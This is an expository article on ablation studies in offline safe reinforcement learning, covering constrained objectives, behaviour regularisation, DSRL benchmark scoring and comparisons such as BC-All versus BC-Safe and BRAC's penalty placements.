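# Ablation studies in offline safe reinforcement learning

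## What offline safe reinforcement learning is and what an ablation tests

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded experience how to earn high reward while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, the program that acts, tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records events such as collisions. Offline reinforcement learning replaces trial and error with a dataset collected earlier, and the algorithm learns from that alone. The combination appeals to people who build robots, vehicles and industrial controllers because the policy can't cause accidents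 during training.

Algorithms for this problem combine several parts, and researchers cannot tell from a final score which part produced it. They therefore run ablations, in which they remove or alter one part, retrain the algorithm and compare the results. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) traces the idea to neuroscience, where many early insights about brain regions came from observing what changed after those regions were damaged.

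### Reward under a cost limit

OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer keeps the fine constant and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate at the start and let the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

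The formal version of this setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward function and a cost function. One run from start to finish is an episode. Writing R for the total reward of an episode and C for its total cost, the problem is:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

Here E is the average over many episodes and κ is the cost limit, which a person chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a limit rather than a fixed penalty because a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will give the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too severe may keep the agent from learning anything.

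The adjustable fine has a name in mathematics, the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. It folds the limit into a single quantity to maximise:

E[R] − λ (E[C] − κ), with λ ≥ 0

After each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier, using an estimate Ĉ of the current policy's cost and a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ − κ))

λ is the penalty for each unit of cost, and it rises while the policy is over the cost limit and falls while the policy is under it.

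A policy can meet a limit on average cost even if some episodes exceed it. With κ = 10, a policy that has a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 20 in the other half meets the limit exactly. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) calls this kind of limit a soft constraint and contrasts it with a hard constraint, which forbids unsafe states altogether. Some recent algorithms train with hard constraints, but the usual benchmark still evaluates them by average cost.

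### Learning from a fixed dataset

The dataset is a list of transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken, the next state, the reward and the cost. The policy that produced those actions is the behaviour policy, π_β. It is usually unknown, and it is often a mixture of several policies, some safe and some not.

Working from such data adds a second constraint. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, state the full objective as:

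maximise E[V_r(s)] subject to E[V_c(s)] ≤ κ and D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε

V_r(s) is the expected reward when policy π starts from state s, and V_c(s) is the corresponding expected cost. D measures how far π departs from the behaviour policy, and ε is the most departure the designer will tolerate.

The reason for the extra constraint lies in the critics, the learned functions that stand in for experience the agent cannot have. There are two:

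Q_r(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting with action a in state s and following π afterwards

Q_c(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ], under the same conditions

The reward critic Q_r estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the cost critic Q_c estimates how much cost will follow it. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less in both estimates. The cost limit κ, however, usually refers to undiscounted cost. An episode with a cost of 0.04 at each of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 40, but its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is only about 4. An algorithm has to convert one scale to the other before it compares Q_c with κ.

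Both critics are neural networks that learn partly from their own output. For each transition in the dataset, training moves Q_r(s, a) towards r + γV_r(s′), the recorded reward plus the discounted value that the critic currently assigns to the next state s′. The cost critic learns the same way, with c + γV_c(s′) as its target.

This works reasonably well for actions that appear often in the data. But suppose every driver in the dataset brakes at red lights. The data then contain no examples of accelerating there, so the critics estimate that action's reward and cost by extrapolating from other situations. Some of these estimates will be too favourable by chance. Because training steers the policy towards actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, it favours the unseen actions with these errors. If the value of the next state depends on such an action, the error also passes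 into the estimates for earlier states. An agent with access to the environment would run the red light once, crash and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't collect the data it needs to do so.

A cost limit makes these errors more consequential. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that small biases in a critic rarely matter much in standard offline learning. Under a cost limit, however, underestimating cost removes almost all of the safety penalty and produces a risky policy, while overestimating it produces an overly cautious one. They saw both failures in a single algorithm, CPQ, which far exceeded the limit on some robot tasks and barely moved on driving tasks. The Lagrange multiplier λ doesn't prevent these failures, because offline it is driven by an estimate Ĉ that has to come from the cost critic or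 another model of the same data. A critic that underestimates cost can therefore push λ to zero, so that the limit is no longer enforced.

One line of defence is to make the critics themselves more cautious. Conservative Q-learning, for example, pushes down the estimated value of actions that the dataset does not contain. Another is to keep the policy near the data, and the standard yardstick for that is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use it for D in the objective above. In a given state it equals:

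D_KL(π ‖ π_β) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) ), summed over actions a

The divergence is large when the new policy often takes actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. Suppose drivers in the data brake at an amber light 99% of the time and accelerate 1% of the time. A policy that brakes 90% of the time and accelerates 10% of the time has a divergence of about 0.14, and a policy that does each 50% of the time has a divergence of about 1.61. If no driver in the data ever accelerated, any policy that sometimes does so has infinite divergence.

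In practice many algorithms replace the hard tolerance ε with a penalty, the KL term, whose weight is α. Put together with the critics and the multiplier, the policy then maximises:

E[ Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a) ] − α D_KL(π ‖ π_β)

Policy extraction is the step that turns the critics into a policy, whether by this formula or another. An ablation can remove or change each symbol in the formula. The KL term can work against safety because it contains no information about cost. If the behaviour policy drove recklessly, a large α pulls the new policy towards reckless driving, however accurate the cost critic is.

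Not every algorithm has all of these parts. Koirala and colleagues leave out the explicit KL constraint because their policy is a generative model that learns to reproduce actions from the dataset, which already keeps it close to the data. Keswani and colleagues penalise the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. They also need no multiplier, because each transition trains the policy on either reward or safety, depending on whether the critics estimate that the agent can still avoid violations from that state. Both designs still include behaviour regularisation, the general name for any penalty on departing from the data.

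### How the DSRL benchmark scores a policy

Most ablations in this field use tasks from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released. Its 38 tasks come from three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium has 21, in which simple robots steer around hazards or legged robots run under a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight shorter running and circling tasks, and MetaDrive has nine driving tasks. Liu and colleagues built the datasets by training a range of safe learning algorithms under varying cost limits, pooling the trajectories and discarding many near-duplicates. The behaviour policy in DSRL is therefore a deliberate mixture that ranges from cautious to reckless.

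Raw rewards differ enormously between tasks, so the benchmark rescales them:

normalised reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

R_π is the policy's average episode reward, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest episode rewards on record for the task. (The published formula multiplies by 100, but the results tables print fractions.) A policy can score above 1 or below 0, because the records are not hard bounds. Cost gets a different treatment:

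normalised cost = (C_π + δ) / (κ + δ)

C_π is the average episode cost, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. Apart from δ, the score is the cost divided by the limit, so a score of 1 or less counts as safe and a score of 2 means twice the permitted cost.

The standard protocol evaluates an algorithm at three cost limits per task: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. At each limit, it uses three random seeds, which control the randomness in training, and runs 20 evaluation episodes per seed. An entry in a results table is therefore an average over 180 episodes. For most algorithms, these episodes come from nine separately trained policies, because few algorithms can switch to a new limit without retraining.

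Averaging over limits can hide a violation. A policy that incurs a cost of 30 on a Safety-Gymnasium task whatever the limit has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at the three limits. The mean is about 0.88, so the table lists the policy as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

Some papers also depart from the protocol. Keswani and colleagues use a single, tighter cost limit for each simulator, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. On CarGoal1, a task in which a small car robot drives to a goal, Liu and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.33 for plain imitation of the whole dataset, while Keswani and colleagues report 1.54. Much of that gap comes from the different limits used to normalise cost. Comparisons between a full method and its variants are therefore safest within one paper, under one set of limits.

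### Four ablation designs

**Removal** is the most familiar design. The researcher deletes one part, leaves everything else alone and trains again. This tests whether the full method needs that part when all the others are present. For example, if an algorithm uses both a KL term and a generative model of the recorded actions to keep its policy near the data, deleting either one may change little because the other still constrains the policy. A reader could wrongly conclude that neither part matters, and only deleting both would reveal the mistake.

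Some parts can't simply be removed, such as policy extraction, because an algorithm has to extract a policy somehow. **Replacement** swaps such a part for another that fills the same role, to test whether the original choice is better than the alternative. *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that plan ablations, includes changes to a component as well as deletions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide, rates replacement as the most rigorous design whenever a natural simpler counterpart exists.

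In one ablation, Keswani and colleagues replaced their extraction rule with advantage-weighted regression, a common rule that imitates recorded actions and gives exponentially more weight to those the critics rate highly. They kept the critics and the procedure for choosing actions at test time the same. On two tasks, AntVelocity and DroneCircle, cost varied more during training with the replacement and exceeded the limit at several points, while it stayed under the limit with the original rule. Because so little else changed, the extraction rule is a plausible cause of the difference. Two tasks with three training runs each are limited evidence for a more general claim.

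A **sweep** varies one quantity over several values to show how much of it the method needs and how sensitive the result is to it. For the KL term, the researcher might train with α at 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. The run at α = 0 is the removal ablation, and the other runs show whether a different weight works better. Without them, if the full method uses a badly chosen α, deleting the term could look harmless or even helpful when a better weight would have improved both metrics.

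A sweep can also vary the quality of a part. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tests cost critics trained for 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the usual steps. Violations rose only slightly with the weaker critics, which suggests that the method tolerates an imprecise cost critic. The result does not show that the method would work without one, because even the weakest critic had a fifth of the usual training.

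All three designs change one thing at a time, and so they miss interactions, cases in which the effect of one part depends on another. A **grid** of combinations can find them. With two parts, A and B, the researcher trains four variants (both, A only, B only, neither) and computes:

interaction = (both − A only) − (B only − neither)

The first bracket is what B adds when A is present, and the second is what B adds when A is absent. A result of zero means B adds the same amount either way. In safe reinforcement learning, researchers have to do the calculation twice, once for reward and once for cost.

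Grids grow quickly, since k parts that are each on or off require 2ᵏ variants. Under the full DSRL protocol, four parts would mean 16 variants with nine trained policies each, or 144 training runs for a single task. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study from outside reinforcement learning, tested four optional components using only eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that no component's own effect gets mixed up with an interaction between two others. All eight runs help estimate every effect. The four combinations with a document-search tool averaged 0.880 on the validation tasks and the four without it averaged 0.917, so the tool appears to have hurt performance. With only half the grid, however, some interactions are impossible to tell apart from one another.

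### Reading reward and cost together

An ablation in ordinary reinforcement learning ranks variants by reward alone, while one in offline safe reinforcement learning also measures their safety cost. Liu and colleagues put compliance with the safety limit first and reward second. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies the same order in its results table, where a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1, and only safe policies are compared on reward.

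A comparison of algorithms shows why the order matters. On HalfCheetahVelocity, a running task with a speed limit, Keswani and colleagues list a normalised reward of 1.04 for BCQ-Lag, an older method with a Lagrange multiplier, and 0.95 for their own method. But BCQ-Lag's normalised cost is 57.06, while theirs is 0.00. BCQ-Lag earns the extra reward by running far too fast, so the higher score is not an improvement. CPQ has the opposite problem on AntVelocity, where it has zero cost but its normalised reward of −1.01 makes it useless.

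In an ablation, if removing a part pushes cost over the limit, the part matters for safety, whatever happens to reward. If cost stays under the limit but reward drops, the part matters for reward among safe policies. Some parts matter for both. A drop in cost from 0.6 to 0.2 is not an improvement by itself, because both values are within the limit, and if reward also falls, the variant is just more conservative. This last pattern is common. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), giving more weight to safe trajectories substantially cut the cost of an imitation baseline but often reduced reward notably.

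The detailed ablation results in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) show several of these patterns. Each cell lists normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Variant | PointGoal1 | CarButton1 | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.54 / 2.41 | −0.02 / 1.24 | 0.19 / 1.27 |
| With the full model | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.00 / 1.57 | 0.05 / 0.58 |
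| Without relabelling | 0.28 / 0.25 | −0.03 / 1.22 | 0.17 / 1.01 |

On PointGoal1, the variant without the model earns by far the most reward, but it is ruled out because it incurs more than twice the permitted cost. The variant without relabelling is the best of the three because it is safe and earns four times as much reward as the other safe variant. On CarButton1, no variant is safe and all earn almost no reward, so the small differences in reward are not worth interpreting.

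An average cost of 1.01 is technically unsafe, but it exceeds the limit by only 0.01, which is much less than the variation between training runs. On PointButton1, for instance, the same variant has a cost of 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.39. The average also combines tasks such as PointGoal1, where cost is a quarter of the limit, with tasks such as PointButton2, where it is more than double, so it doesn't show that the policy stays near the limit on each task.

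A pass mark can also make a removal ablation misleading about how parts work together. Suppose an algorithm has two parts, each of which lowers normalised cost by 0.4. The cost is 1.6 with neither part, 1.2 with one and 0.8 with both. The interaction is zero, since each part contributes the same amount with or without the other. But only the complete version meets the safety limit, so a table that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" would make the two parts look as if they worked only in combination.

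Sweeps suit the two-metric problem because they produce a curve. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends plotting one metric against the other, joining the points from each method's sweep and comparing the resulting frontiers. A frontier consists of the points that no other point beats on one metric without losing on the other. With a cost limit, the useful stretch of each frontier is at or below a normalised cost of 1. If removing a part of the algorithm only moves it along the same curve, towards more reward and more cost, adjusting a weight could have done the same. If the whole curve shifts down, so that less reward is available at every safe level of cost, the part contributed something that the weight could not replace.

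## Behaviour cloning on all trajectories or only on safe ones

Behaviour cloning (BC) is the simplest way to learn a policy from recorded data. A network sees each state in the dataset and learns to reproduce the action that followed. There is no critic and no Lagrange multiplier. Training maximises:

E[log π(a|s)], averaged over the state–action pairs in the dataset

Neither reward nor cost appears in this formula, so the obvious way to make the clone safer is to change what it copies. In DSRL, Liu and colleagues included two baselines that differ in this way. BC-All trains on every trajectory, and BC-Safe trains only on trajectories whose total cost is within the limit κ. The network and the number of training steps stay the same, so this is one of the simplest controlled comparisons in the field.

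With enough data, BC-All converges on the behaviour policy π_β. BC-Safe converges on a reweighted version of it:

π_safe(a|s) = π_β(a|s) × P(C ≤ κ | s, a) / P(C ≤ κ | s)

P(C ≤ κ | s, a) is the share of episodes that stayed within the limit, among those in which the agent took action a in state s. Suppose 80% of drivers brake at an amber light and 20% accelerate, and that 90% of the braking episodes but only 30% of the accelerating ones end within the limit. After filtering, 92% of the remaining drivers brake and 8% accelerate. The filter partly replaces a cost critic, but crudely, because it keeps or discards whole episodes and retains reckless ones that happened to stay within the limit.

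### The scores from 2023

Liu and colleagues published averages for 23 representative tasks and, in an appendix, for all 38. Each cell lists normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Simulator | Tasks | BC-All | BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 15 | 0.34 / 2.30 | 0.27 / 0.60 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | all 21 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 5 | 0.57 / 3.35 | 0.48 / 0.84 |
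| Bullet-Safety-Gym | all 8 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 3 | 0.49 / 2.09 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| MetaDrive | all 9 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

Across the full set of tasks, BC-All stays within the cost limit on seven and BC-Safe on 31. Filtering out unsafe trajectories lowers reward by about a quarter in Safety-Gymnasium, a fifth in Bullet-Safety-Gym and more than half in MetaDrive. On some tasks, reward does not fall. On AntVelocity, for example, filtering cuts cost from 3.72 to 0.29 and reward stays at 0.98.

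The averages exaggerate how badly BC-All does on a typical task. HalfCheetahVelocity's cost of 13.10 makes up more than a third of the total used to compute the 2.30 average, and the median cost across those 15 tasks is only 1.05.

BC-Safe exceeds the cost limit on seven tasks in Liu and colleagues' results, although they write that it stays within the limit on all tasks. On most of the seven, filtering lowers the cost but not to within the limit, as on CarCircle2, where it falls from 6.44 to 3.38.

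Filtering raises cost on only one task, hardsparse, a MetaDrive task with difficult roads and light traffic. Cost there rises from 1.80 to 3.25, and reward falls from 0.42 to 0.17. If the clone had the same raw cost at all three limits (10, 20 and 40), a score of 3.25 would mean a cost of about 56 per episode, more than any episode it learned from. Either the clone drives far worse than its examples or the published number is wrong. An error is plausible, because BC-Safe's costs on the other eight driving tasks lie between 0.14 and 0.40. This task also explains why BC-Safe looks unsafe on average across the three representative MetaDrive tasks but safe across all nine.

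A later result on the same task points the opposite way. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) removed a similar filter from B2R, a sequence model that predicts actions from recent history and from targets for future reward and cost. Cost rose markedly on hardsparse. However, this ablation doesn't fully isolate the filter's effect, because B2R also relabels each training trajectory so that its cost appears to equal the limit exactly. If that step stays in place without the filter, the model learns from unsafe trajectories labelled as within the limit.

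### A repeat in 2026

Newer methods have passed the 2023 scores, so as a ranking they are now mainly of historical interest. B2R, for instance, meets the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. The comparison between BC-All and BC-Safe is still informative, but papers that reprint it don't add evidence. Su and colleagues list the same averages for both as DSRL, to the second decimal, and so do Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*.

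Haroon and Fleming (2026) retrained both BC-All and BC-Safe on 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Certified Safety Curation*. They used one cost limit per task, 20 for the tasks with a speed limit and 25 for the rest. BC-All was within the limit on two tasks and BC-Safe on 12. On the Ant running task, filtering cut raw cost from 175 to 6 and left reward almost unchanged. On PointGoal1, it cut cost from 37 to 13 but also cut reward from 17.5 to 10.4.

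The results therefore agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size on a given task. BC-All ignores the cost limit, so its 2023 scores can be converted back to raw costs. On Walker2dVelocity, the published score of 3.88 corresponds to a raw cost of about 133, whereas Haroon and Fleming measured 10. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the two figures are about 449 and 106. Haroon and Fleming's BC-All result comes from a single training run, and Gong and colleagues report a spread of 3.38 around the Walker2dVelocity score, so chance may explain much of the gap.

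Haroon and Fleming also pooled episodes across the 15 tasks and estimated that the probability of an episode exceeding the limit was 0.63 for BC-All and 0.24 for the policy cloned from only the safe trajectories.

### What else the filter changes

Removing unsafe trajectories also leaves less data. If a filter keeps a quarter of the trajectories and the number of training steps is fixed, the network trains on each remaining trajectory four times as often, which makes overfitting more likely. A stricter cost limit κ leaves fewer trajectories, so a sweep over cost limits also varies the dataset size.

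To separate the two effects, Haroon and Fleming counted the safe trajectories in each dataset and trained clones on the same number of trajectories chosen in other ways. Random selection produced an unsafe policy on 14 of 15 tasks, and selecting the highest-reward trajectories did so on all 15. A smaller dataset therefore doesn't explain BC-Safe's low cost.

Another control tested whether the filter works only because it picks low-reward trajectories. Policies cloned from the lowest-reward trajectories were safe on eight tasks. But on four of the five speed-limit tasks they violated the limit badly, even though the trajectories they copied had low cost.

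That last result shows that safe examples do not guarantee a safe policy. A clone's small copying errors can lead it into states that no careful episode contains, where it has no example of how to recover. BC-Safe has the same weakness. It trains only on safe trajectories, yet in the 2026 runs its average cost on Swimmer was 37 against a limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming attribute large overshoots like this one to cloning error, and small ones to the filter's sharp cutoff, which admits trajectories right up to the limit and leaves the clone no margin.

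The amount of safe data also matters. Su and colleagues trained B2R on random subsets of the safe trajectories, with a cost limit of 10. Each cell again lists normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Share of safe data kept | BallCircle | DroneCircle | easysparse | mediummean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59 / 2.50 | 0.37 / 2.37 | 0.60 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.44 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.43 / 2.57 |
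| 50% | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.06 |

All the policies in this table were trained only on safe trajectories, but on the two circling tasks the policy exceeds the cost limit when only 5% of those trajectories are kept. The driving tasks don't show this trend. On mediummean, the cost rises to 2.57 between much lower values at 5% and 50%, which suggests that three training runs are too few to measure the effect there. If the circling pattern also holds for plain cloning, the gap between BC-All and BC-Safe understates the value of clean data, because training on fewer trajectories offsets some of BC-Safe's gain.

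Filtering can also keep trajectories that were safe only by luck. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal, Button and Push tasks, the simulator places the robot and the obstacles at random. Liu and colleagues note that some episodes begin with a clear path to the goal, so the robot earns high reward and zero cost without having to avoid anything. These episodes pass the filter, but the cloned policy learns little about hazards from them.

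The trajectories that BC-Safe discards contain information about what to avoid. Gong and colleagues trained a policy to make desirable trajectories (safe, with high reward) more likely and undesirable ones less likely, then retrained it with each group alone. On three tasks, the desirable group alone gave high reward and fairly low cost, but using both groups worked best. The undesirable group alone gave very low reward and, on AntCircle, very high cost. The desirable-only variant is not quite the same as BC-Safe, because every variant started from a policy cloned from the whole dataset.

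### Why a ranking is not an ablation

DSRL also reports results for algorithms that use critics, but these results may not show what each part of an algorithm contributes. The table below gives each method's averages over all 38 tasks and the number of tasks on which it stays within the limit.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
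| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to the offline methods BCQ and BEAR. In BCQ, a generative model proposes actions that resemble the data and the critic picks among them. BEAR trains a policy under a constraint on its distance from the data. CPQ's cost critic treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe. COptiDICE estimates how often a good policy would visit each recorded state and action, and weights the data accordingly.

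Any two of these methods differ in several parts, so a gap between their scores can't be attributed to any one part. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are the closest pair, since Liu and colleagues gave both the same multiplier settings. On AntVelocity, BCQ-Lag has a reward of 1.02 and a cost of 4.15, while BEAR-Lag has a reward of −1.01 and zero cost. On Walker2dVelocity, BCQ-Lag is instead the safe one, with a cost of 0.17 against 3.10. The cause could be how each method stays near the data, how it extracts a policy, or how well the shared multiplier settings suit it. An ablation would replace one part of BCQ-Lag with BEAR's version and keep everything else fixed.

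Liu and colleagues found that the Q-learning methods (BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ), which use learned critics to choose actions, are sometimes too cautious and sometimes too risky, and that COptiDICE is similarly inconsistent. BEAR-Lag earns almost no reward on the driving tasks and incurs nearly four times the permitted cost in Bullet-Safety-Gym. CPQ is safe on 20 tasks, including all nine driving tasks, but its normalised reward is negative on every driving task. Liu and colleagues attribute these problems to inaccurate cost estimates. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but confirming it would require an ablation, because none of the benchmark's comparisons changes only the cost critic.

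Behaviour cloning is still a useful baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it as the first baseline in any offline study, because if a more complicated algorithm can't beat it, the data may not contain enough information for improvement, or the algorithm may be overfitting its value estimates. For offline safe learning, BC-Safe is the fairer baseline, since it at least uses the cost labels. An ablation showing that one critic outperforms another is of limited interest if both perform worse than BC-Safe.

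### Thinned and corrupted datasets

Liu and colleagues used DSRL's tools for altering its datasets to test how much results depend on the data. When they thinned the datasets, most algorithms had higher costs. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive, while the results of CDT, a sequence model that takes a target reward and cost as inputs, changed little. An ablation of BCQ-Lag on a small dataset could therefore have a different result from the same ablation on a large one.

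A second tool adds outliers by relabelling 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, to imitate faulty records or reckless behaviour that happened to turn out well. With these outliers, CPQ did much worse on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, earning lower reward and incurring higher cost. A safety filter is vulnerable to the same problem because it selects trajectories by their labels. If a dataset has 300 safe and 700 unsafe trajectories, relabelling 10% of the unsafe ones lets 70 of them through the filter, and they make up about 19% of the resulting 370-trajectory training set.

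Liu and colleagues also trained the same algorithms on datasets with some trajectories removed. For a "tempting" dataset, they removed the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the range, so that high reward appeared only with high cost. Policies trained on this dataset usually had higher reward and higher cost in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Removing the high-reward trajectories from the high-cost half tended to lower cost.

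Haroon and Fleming show how large this dependence can be for a single algorithm. On two navigation tasks, CDT exceeded the limit by nearly 50% when trained on the full dataset, and lowering its cost target to a fifth of the limit did not make it safe. They then retrained it on trajectories selected using a learned safety score. On the four tasks where their statistical test could certify the selection as mostly safe, all 36 training runs stayed within the limit.

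An ablation on one dataset therefore measures what a part of the algorithm contributes given that dataset's mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour. A KL term, for example, may lower cost when most trajectories are safe and raise it when most are unsafe. To test this, a researcher can train with and without the term on both the original and the tempting dataset, then calculate the interaction between the term and the data in the same way as for two parts of an algorithm.

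## Penalising departure from the data in the actor or in the critic

Before cost limits became common in offline reinforcement learning, researchers were already penalising policies for departing from the data. Two studies, from 2019 and 2023, set the pattern for ablating that penalty, and both test methods that maximise reward without a cost function. Newer methods score higher, but designers of offline safe algorithms still have to decide how to measure departure from the behaviour policy and where to apply the penalty.

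By 2019, several offline algorithms kept the policy near the data, but they differed in many ways at once. BEAR, for example, trained four critics where BCQ trained two. It also adjusted the weight of its penalty during training, while another method used a KL term with a fixed weight. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn which of these differences mattered. They built a framework called BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic) that reproduces the earlier algorithms as different settings of the same few options, so that researchers can change one option at a time.

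### One penalty, two places to put it

An actor-critic algorithm trains its policy, called the actor, and its critic in alternation. With no cost limit there is only a reward critic, written Q here. BRAC's actor maximises:

E[Q(s, a)] − α D(π(·|s), π_β(·|s)), with a drawn from π

As before, D can be KL divergence or another distance. For each recorded transition, training moves Q(s, a) towards this target:

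r + γ [ Q̄(s′, a′) − α D(π(·|s′), π_β(·|s′)) ], with a′ drawn from π

Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady. Wu and colleagues compare two versions. In "policy regularisation", α is positive in the actor's objective and zero in the critic's target, while in "value penalty" it is positive in both. The second version therefore adds a critic penalty to the actor penalty, and BRAC has no variant that penalises the critic alone.

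Including the penalty in the critic makes the policy account for future departures from the data. Suppose a car reaches a fork. On the left road the policy can copy recorded drivers closely, but on the right road it will diverge from them by 0.5 at each of the next ten steps. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the value penalty lowers the critic's estimate for turning right by about 4.7. Policy regularisation does not lower this estimate, and its penalty applies only once the car is on the right road.

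The two penalties also overlap. The actor penalty discourages the policy from choosing an out-of-distribution action as a′, and the critic penalty lowers the target if the policy chooses one anyway. If the actor penalty works well, the critic penalty has little effect.

### Estimating KL without knowing the behaviour policy

Computing the KL divergence requires the probability that π_β gives to an action, but the dataset contains only the actions themselves. In a task with continuous actions, the dataset often has just one action for each state.

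One solution is to clone the behaviour policy first, with the same objective as BC-All. The algorithm then draws actions from the new policy and averages the difference between two log-probabilities:

D_KL ≈ average of [ log π(a|s) − log π̂_β(a|s) ], with a drawn from π

Here π̂_β is the cloned policy, and its errors carry over into the penalty. For an action that is rare in the data, the clone's probability is an extrapolation. The clone can also be too simple to fit the data. For example, if half the drivers in the data drive slowly and half drive fast, and the clone is a single bell curve over speeds, its peak lies at a speed that nobody drove, and the penalty steers the policy towards that speed.

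The other solution avoids the clone by rewriting the divergence as a maximisation, known as its dual form. For KL, the version that Wu and colleagues use is equivalent to:

D_KL(π ‖ π_β) = max over h > 0 of { E_π[log h(a)] − E_πβ[h(a)] + 1 }

This requires only samples from each policy, and the dataset supplies the ones from π_β. A neural network represents h and is trained alongside the policy. The best h is the ratio π/π_β. If the earlier drivers brake at an amber light 99% of the time and the policy brakes 90% of the time, the best h is 0.91 for braking and 10 for accelerating. The expression then equals 0.14, as the direct formula does. Any other h gives a smaller number, and an h of 1 everywhere gives zero. The estimate of how far the policy has moved can therefore be too low if the network is poorly trained. Wu and colleagues updated the network three times per training step because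 a single update worked less well.

Wu and colleagues also tested two other distances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which BEAR uses, compares how similar the new policy's actions are to one another and to the behaviour policy's actions. Calculating it requires several samples from both policies in the same state, so it also requires a clone of the behaviour policy. Wasserstein distance, which they estimated in dual form, measures how far probability has to move to turn one policy into the other.

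### What BRAC varied and found

The experiments used four tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which legged bodies called Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d learn to move forward. For each task, Wu and colleagues trained a policy online until it reached a moderate score, then recorded five datasets of a million transitions each. One dataset contains that policy's unaltered behaviour. The other four add different kinds and amounts of noise, and 20% of their transitions come from purely random actions.

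Wu and colleagues tuned each variant separately over six policy learning rates and five regularisation strengths. Running these 30 settings on 20 datasets takes 600 training runs per variant, before any repeats. For each task, they chose the setting with the best average over the five datasets, and they report results over five random seeds.

The search affected the conclusions. When Wu and colleagues gave the KL variant the settings that suited MMD, KL looked worse, and the difference disappeared once each had its own settings. The weights they searched ran from 3 to 300 for MMD and from 0.1 to 10 for KL, so the same α can be weak for one distance and strong for another. (Retuning each variant is a general requirement for ablations, and other studies have often skipped it.)

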